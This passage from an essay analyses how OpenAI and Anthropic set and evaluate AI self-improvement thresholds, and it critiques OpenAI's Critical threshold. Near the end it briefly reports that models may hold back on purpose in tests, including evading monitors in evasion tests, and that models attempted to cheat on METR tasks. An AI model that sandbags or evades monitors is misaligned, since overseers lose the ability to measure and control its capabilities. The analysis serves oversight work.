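|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: progress doubles | Speedup | Yes, if the acceleration is likely to last |
| Anthropic: models could replace all research staff | Speedup, with discovery unstated | For the applied work, but not as evidence of invention |
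| OpenAI High: an engineer assistant for every researcher | Speedup | Yes, beyond what researchers had in 2024 |
| OpenAI Critical: a generation in a fifth of the time | Speedup | Yes, if the pace lasts |
| OpenAI Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Unclear, but probably includes discovery | Not as evidence of discovery |

Both companies do distinguish known threats from new ones for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in this area if it can help a novice create a known threat, and it can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic has separate thresholds for novel and non-novel weapons. The threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model could replace scarce expertise that only a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds, could otherwise supply.

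OpenAI's biological threshold also shows how to treat knowledge that people could have found without the model. It is based on how much a model helps compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A fact that a novice could have looked up in 2021 therefore adds little, wherever the model learned it, but help with applying known facts counts.

The companies might not need the same distinction for AI research. A new pathogen could be worse than a known one, whereas fast AI progress is dangerous because of its speed, wherever the methods came from. This reasoning works for thresholds that measure speed, but not for thresholds for replacing or outperforming scientists, where an evaluator has to know whether to look for new ideas.

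### The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. It rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High. Astra is the first model with a High rating that OpenAI has released to the public, though an internal model may have reached that level earlier. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with admitting the rating rather than avoiding it, but doubted that its precautions would be enough "if it mattered most".

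The rating supports only the claim that Astra helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a good engineer would, not that it improves itself unaided or comes up with new training methods. The rating is easy to misread because the category is called "self-improvement", and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives both models' ratings without defining High.

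OpenAI's procedure for such ratings starts with automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, then weighs the scores and everything else it knows, including how sound the tests are. It can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as a study by outside experts. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

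A score doesn't trigger a rating by itself, so the company can consider contamination before assigning one. When the rating is about assistance, the advisory group should discount results that depend on prior exposure to the answers, but not results that depend on knowledge of published methods.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess the High level from those it calls informational. Readers can ask the same questions about the first set as they would about a public benchmark. Records of real work are also relevant evidence. OpenAI's figures on how often agents finish researchers' tasks, described earlier, come close to the definition of High because they concern its own staff. But they measure success rather than time saved, and the threshold compares today's researchers with those of 2024.

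OpenAI would have to stop development at the Critical level. The card's table of contents lists sections on testing for that level in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement it lists only tests for the High level and informational tests. The card may discuss Critical self-improvement elsewhere.

### Testing models on unpublished problems

A developer can test its models on research problems that its staff ran into and never published. Suppose a training run kept failing, and researchers took two days to trace the fault to a rounding error. The developer gives a model the same code and logs, and the model finds the error in an hour. Because the answer was never published, answer exposure is very unlikely, provided the developer kept its notes and corrected code out of the training data.

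The model can still use published techniques to find this sort of fault. Unpublished problems are therefore suitable for testing whether a model reaches OpenAI's High level, but solving them isn't evidence of discovery. This is true even though the researchers took two days, because a familiar kind of fault can still be hard to find.

Keeping the problems secret also prevents outsiders from judging how hard they are, how closely they resemble ordinary research, or how many have a usable published method. A company could partly address this by publishing a few retired problems and describing the mix of tasks in the rest.

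OpenAI has built tests of both kinds in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its descriptions of them. One test, Bio-Probe, uses 21 experimental results that seven academics have not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It can draw on all of published biology but can't look up the results. The test suits a claim about practical help, such as choosing which hypotheses to test, although 21 results are too few to measure the model's accuracy precisely.

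In the other test, EUREKA-Bench, a model has to develop new methods for predicting things like protein stability. OpenAI measures how accurate the method's predictions are and grades its novelty separately, much as InnoGym does. The novelty grade is only as reliable as the grader, but separate scores for accuracy and novelty would suit the "superhuman research scientist" threshold much better than a single score.

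### When a company can no longer rule a threshold out

Companies usually show that a model is below a threshold by pointing to tests it fails, which gets harder as models improve. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the company acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

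As long as a model fails simple tasks, those failures are enough to show that it can't do entry-level work. Once it passes most of the tests, the company can only claim this by arguing that entry-level work includes something the tests leave out. People can reasonably disagree about what that is, so some subjectivity is hard to avoid.

A company that doesn't want to declare that its model has crossed a threshold could argue that the model only repeats what it has read. That would have been a poor argument about AI R&D-4, because entry-level researchers also mostly apply known methods. It would be a better argument against the claim that a model can replace a whole research staff, but the company would need to show that the work the model can't do requires new ideas. There is no indication that Anthropic argued this way about Opus 4.6.

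Anthropic responded by making one of the precautions independent of the rating. The old policy required a report analyzing the risks from misaligned models once a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold, and published one for Opus 4.6. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about a rating when the precaution takes little work, but it would be much harder with a precaution such as halting development.

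Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the old policy. Replacing an entire research staff is much harder than replacing an entry-level researcher, so the current threshold is easier to rule out for now. The same difficulty will probably return as models approach the new threshold. Anthropic writes in the current version that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder precautions, might be sensible.

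### Which way the errors run

An evaluator can go wrong by discounting recall or by giving it too much credit, and the consequences are different.

Discounting prior knowledge can hide a real acceleration. In the example where agents raised a laboratory's overall speed by a factor of 1.92, an evaluator who excluded published methods might have found no speedup at all. The company might then keep weaker security around a model that had nearly doubled its researchers' output.

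Treating recall as discovery can raise a false alarm. Agents solved the Sokoban task with decade-old training methods. If a company thought the agents had invented these methods, it might conclude that a superhuman research scientist was close. Under OpenAI's framework, that conclusion could stop development. A false alarm would be expensive, and people might take the next alarm less seriously.

The same mistake can also hide what a model still lacks. Anthropic expects that, at its threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments. A model that knows every published safety test could look qualified for that work. If it can't think of new tests, it will miss kinds of failure that nobody has described, and the company may have stopped assigning people to look for them.

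A mixed score can even hide the emergence of the ability to discover. In the invented test from earlier, 90 percent of the tasks have a published method. The agent averages 0.70 on those and 0.25 on the rest, for a total of 0.655. Suppose a later model averages 0.70 on both kinds of task. That would be a very important change, but the total would rise only to 0.70. A model that only got a little better at applying published methods, from 0.70 to 0.75, would have the same total. A company that tracks only the total couldn't tell these two models apart.

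How sure a company should be before it acts depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that a model has reached a threshold, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. If the company takes precautions, it can expect to lose (1 − p)F, and if it doesn't, it can expect to lose pM. Precautions are therefore the better choice when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If failing to notice that a model has crossed the threshold would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act once p, the probability that the model has crossed it, exceeds 10 percent. If it would do only twice as much harm, the company should act once p exceeds 33 percent. A false alarm at OpenAI's High level does little harm, since the framework requires only stricter security, and the company already had to strengthen its security for Astra because of the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity.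 Weak evidence should therefore be enough for a High rating, and evaluators should be slow to dismiss a result because the model recalled something. A mistaken Critical rating does more harm because it halts development, but missing a Critical capability also does more harm than missing a High one.

Scores can also be too low for reasons unrelated to recall. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. A model might also hold back on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, in tests that pushed the model to evade them. If a company suspects a model is holding back, a low score on a discovery test offers little reassurance. In that case, OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or to assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's ability.

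### Criticism of OpenAI's Critical threshold

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) criticizes OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Its main objections are that the threshold takes effect too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed it.

The critic argues that the leading indicator would apply too late, because a model would already be better than the best human researchers by then. The lagging indicator requires AI to advance five times as fast for "several months". If that means six months, AI would make two and a half years of progress (6 × 5 = 30 months) before OpenAI had to stop. The critic rounds this up to about three years and notes that Anthropic uses a factor of two.

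OpenAI's framework commits it to start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and to add protections for models it forecasts will become Critical. The High level is also partly meant to prepare the company before a model reaches Critical. But for self-improvement, the High level requires only better security, so OpenAI could go from a modest speedup to almost five times the old pace without being required to slow down. Anthropic's lower threshold doesn't require a halt either, which weakens the comparison between the two companies.

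The objection about vague terms is stronger. OpenAI doesn't define a generation or say how to tell when two improvements are equivalent. It's unclear, for example, whether the step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would count. OpenAI also doesn't specify how many months "several" means, or what would make an agent a superhuman scientist.

A fixed test score would be easy to check, but a model could reach it by recalling answers, or a company could train its models to stay just below it. The advisory group's broader judgement can take both problems into account, which is a fair reason for OpenAI not to tie the threshold to one benchmark. It doesn't explain why OpenAI leaves "generation" and "several months" undefined.

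The lower threshold the critic wants would also be harder to measure. The critic cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long training algorithms take to become twice as efficient, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the true doubling time fell from 12 months to 6, both values would lie inside that interval, and nobody could be confident that it had changed. A fivefold acceleration would cut it from 12 months to 2.4, well outside the interval. On this measure, a twofold acceleration would therefore give an earlier warning but be much harder to detect, which is a problem for Anthropic's threshold as well.

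The third objection is that OpenAI evaluates its own models. According to the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, outside organisations tested its abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and another checked whether it underperformed on purpose, but nobody outside OpenAI evaluated self-improvement. The framework allows for independent testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it.

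Outside evaluation is harder in this area because the best evidence is how a company's own researchers work with a model on secret projects. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating, which a company trying to hide its models' abilities would have avoided. That is real evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do at the Critical level, because the High rating required little that the company wasn't already doing, while a Critical rating could stop its most valuable work.

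Anthropic's policy has a similar problem. It guarantees an outside review of a risk report only if the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. An outsider who thought Anthropic had wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold would therefore have no automatic right to check. It helps that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can ask for a review at any time.

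The critic has two further worries about what happens after a model reaches Critical. First, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It has to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, but it makes that judgement itself. Second, OpenAI has not defined which safeguards would be good enough for Critical self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another outside reading, noted the same gap for Critical levels in general. In cybersecurity, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after it realised that GPT-6 Astra might already be Critical. Something similar could happen with self-improvement, where there may be less time to prepare.

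The critic instead proposes that companies halt when a model's METR time horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper that gets into the NeurIPS conference.

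This would replace several undefined terms with one number and take the decision away from the company, but someone would still have to interpret the number. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. A time horizon also doesn't distinguish long tasks that use known methods from those that require new ones. A conference paper needs a new contribution, so a model might manage two-month engineering projects well before it could write an acceptable paper. That model might already justify a halt if the danger is speed. But if the threshold is meant to detect a research scientist, an independent body should report results separately for tasks with and without a published method.
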